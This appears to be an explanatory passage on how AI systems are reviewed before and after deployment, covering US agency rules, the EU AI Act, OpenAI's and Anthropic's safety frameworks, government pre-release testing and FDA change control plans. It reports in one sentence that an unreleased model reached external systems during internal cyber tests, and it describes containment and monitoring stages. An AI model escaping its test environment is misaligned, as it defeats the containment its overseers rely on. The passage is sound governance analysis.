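FedScoop found very few agencies using waivers. One waiver exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review, although the Energy Department did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may rarely have needed waivers, or they may have had easier ways to avoid the requirements.

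The silence of the five departments matters most for high-stakes uses of AI. Homeland Security, for example, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration.

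### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the provider, the company that offers the system under its own name, mainly responsible. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* (text as of July 2026) requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks of the intended purpose and evaluate those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a provider cannot offset an unacceptable risk with improvements elsewhere.

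Before the system reaches the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The law therefore requires something like a blocking criterion. But the provider chooses the threshold and could set one it knows the system will pass.

The provider then has to show that it has met the requirements, in what the Act calls a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the original rules for who carries this out, which the EU has since amended in part. Under those rules, providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, such as those for hiring or credit. Biometric systems need assessment by an outside "notified body" unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment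 those laws require.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the standards were late. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, and it covers how a company manages quality in general. Without the others, a provider has little official guidance on what threshold is acceptable. Waiting until 2027 to choose a threshold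 would still be unwise, since the evidence takes months to collect.

### How the leading developers decide

AI companies' own frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. It does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

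According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The capability levels work like a fixed rule, since reaching one triggers a duty, but whether the safeguards are sufficient is a judgement made by people who also run the business. If OpenAI later published the group's recommendations, outsiders could see how often the company's leaders overruled them.

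On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it that month, but with stronger safeguards because of the designation.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for three stages. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, the company tests their alignment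 and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and it adds protections against misuse for the public release. A review that begins just before the public release would miss the first two stages.

Anthropic (2023) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and had revised it seven times by May 2026. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the company has published risk reports that cover all its deployed models. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require a pause.

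Anthropic can also justify deploying a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that both the board and the Trust must approve a report that relies on this argument. The extra approval is sensible because the argument is easy to abuse. If every company compares itself with its rivals, each can judge its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

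Some of this is becoming law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Government access before release

The US government has also tested some models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the government the power to block a release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

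A government doesn't profit from the launch, and it can test for dangers that a company cannot, such as a model's ability to output classified weapons information. However, a company can prepare for a review only if it knows what would count as failure.

### When a change needs a new review

An approval covers the system that the reviewers examined, and that system soon changes. Under OMB's test, a change matters if it alters the system's impact so much that the earlier evaluations would now mislead people. Changes in the setting count as well as changes in the software. If a GP practice dismisses half its phone staff after introducing the triage tool, the old safety case is no longer valid, even though the code is unchanged.

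In the EU, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the European Commission defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements, or one that alters the intended purpose. Its *Recital 128* mentions a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in the first assessment.

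The FDA has a more detailed way of approving changes ahead of time, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan with the device, in three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to evaluate.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how users will learn of the update.
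3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of a symptom chatbot might plan to retrain it every few months on messages with spelling mistakes. The protocol might require 2,000 test cases, a quarter of them new each time, and a lower confidence limit above 95%. If an update doesn't meet these requirements, the maker keeps the old version. The plan would not let the maker offer the chatbot for children, because that would change the intended use.

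These plans suit changes that the maker can foresee and measure. They work less well when a chatbot depends on another company's model, since the maker may not know when the next version will arrive or how it will differ. The maker can ask its supplier for advance notice and for the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

No organisation can repeat its whole review after every update, so it helps to agree in advance which tests each kind of change requires. For the triage tool, the list might begin like this:

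| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording for the emergency advice | Usability test of that critical task |
| New version of the model | Scenario tests, red teaming, a replay of past conversations if patients have agreed, and critical tasks where the replies differ |
| New hosting company | Load and failure tests, and a sample of the scenario tests |
| Fewer staff on the phones | Rehearsal of the manual fallback |
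| Extension to children | The whole review, starting with the use scenarios |

Small changes can also add up, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update. The team should therefore test the combined system before each release and compare it with both last week's version and the last version the reviewers approved in full.
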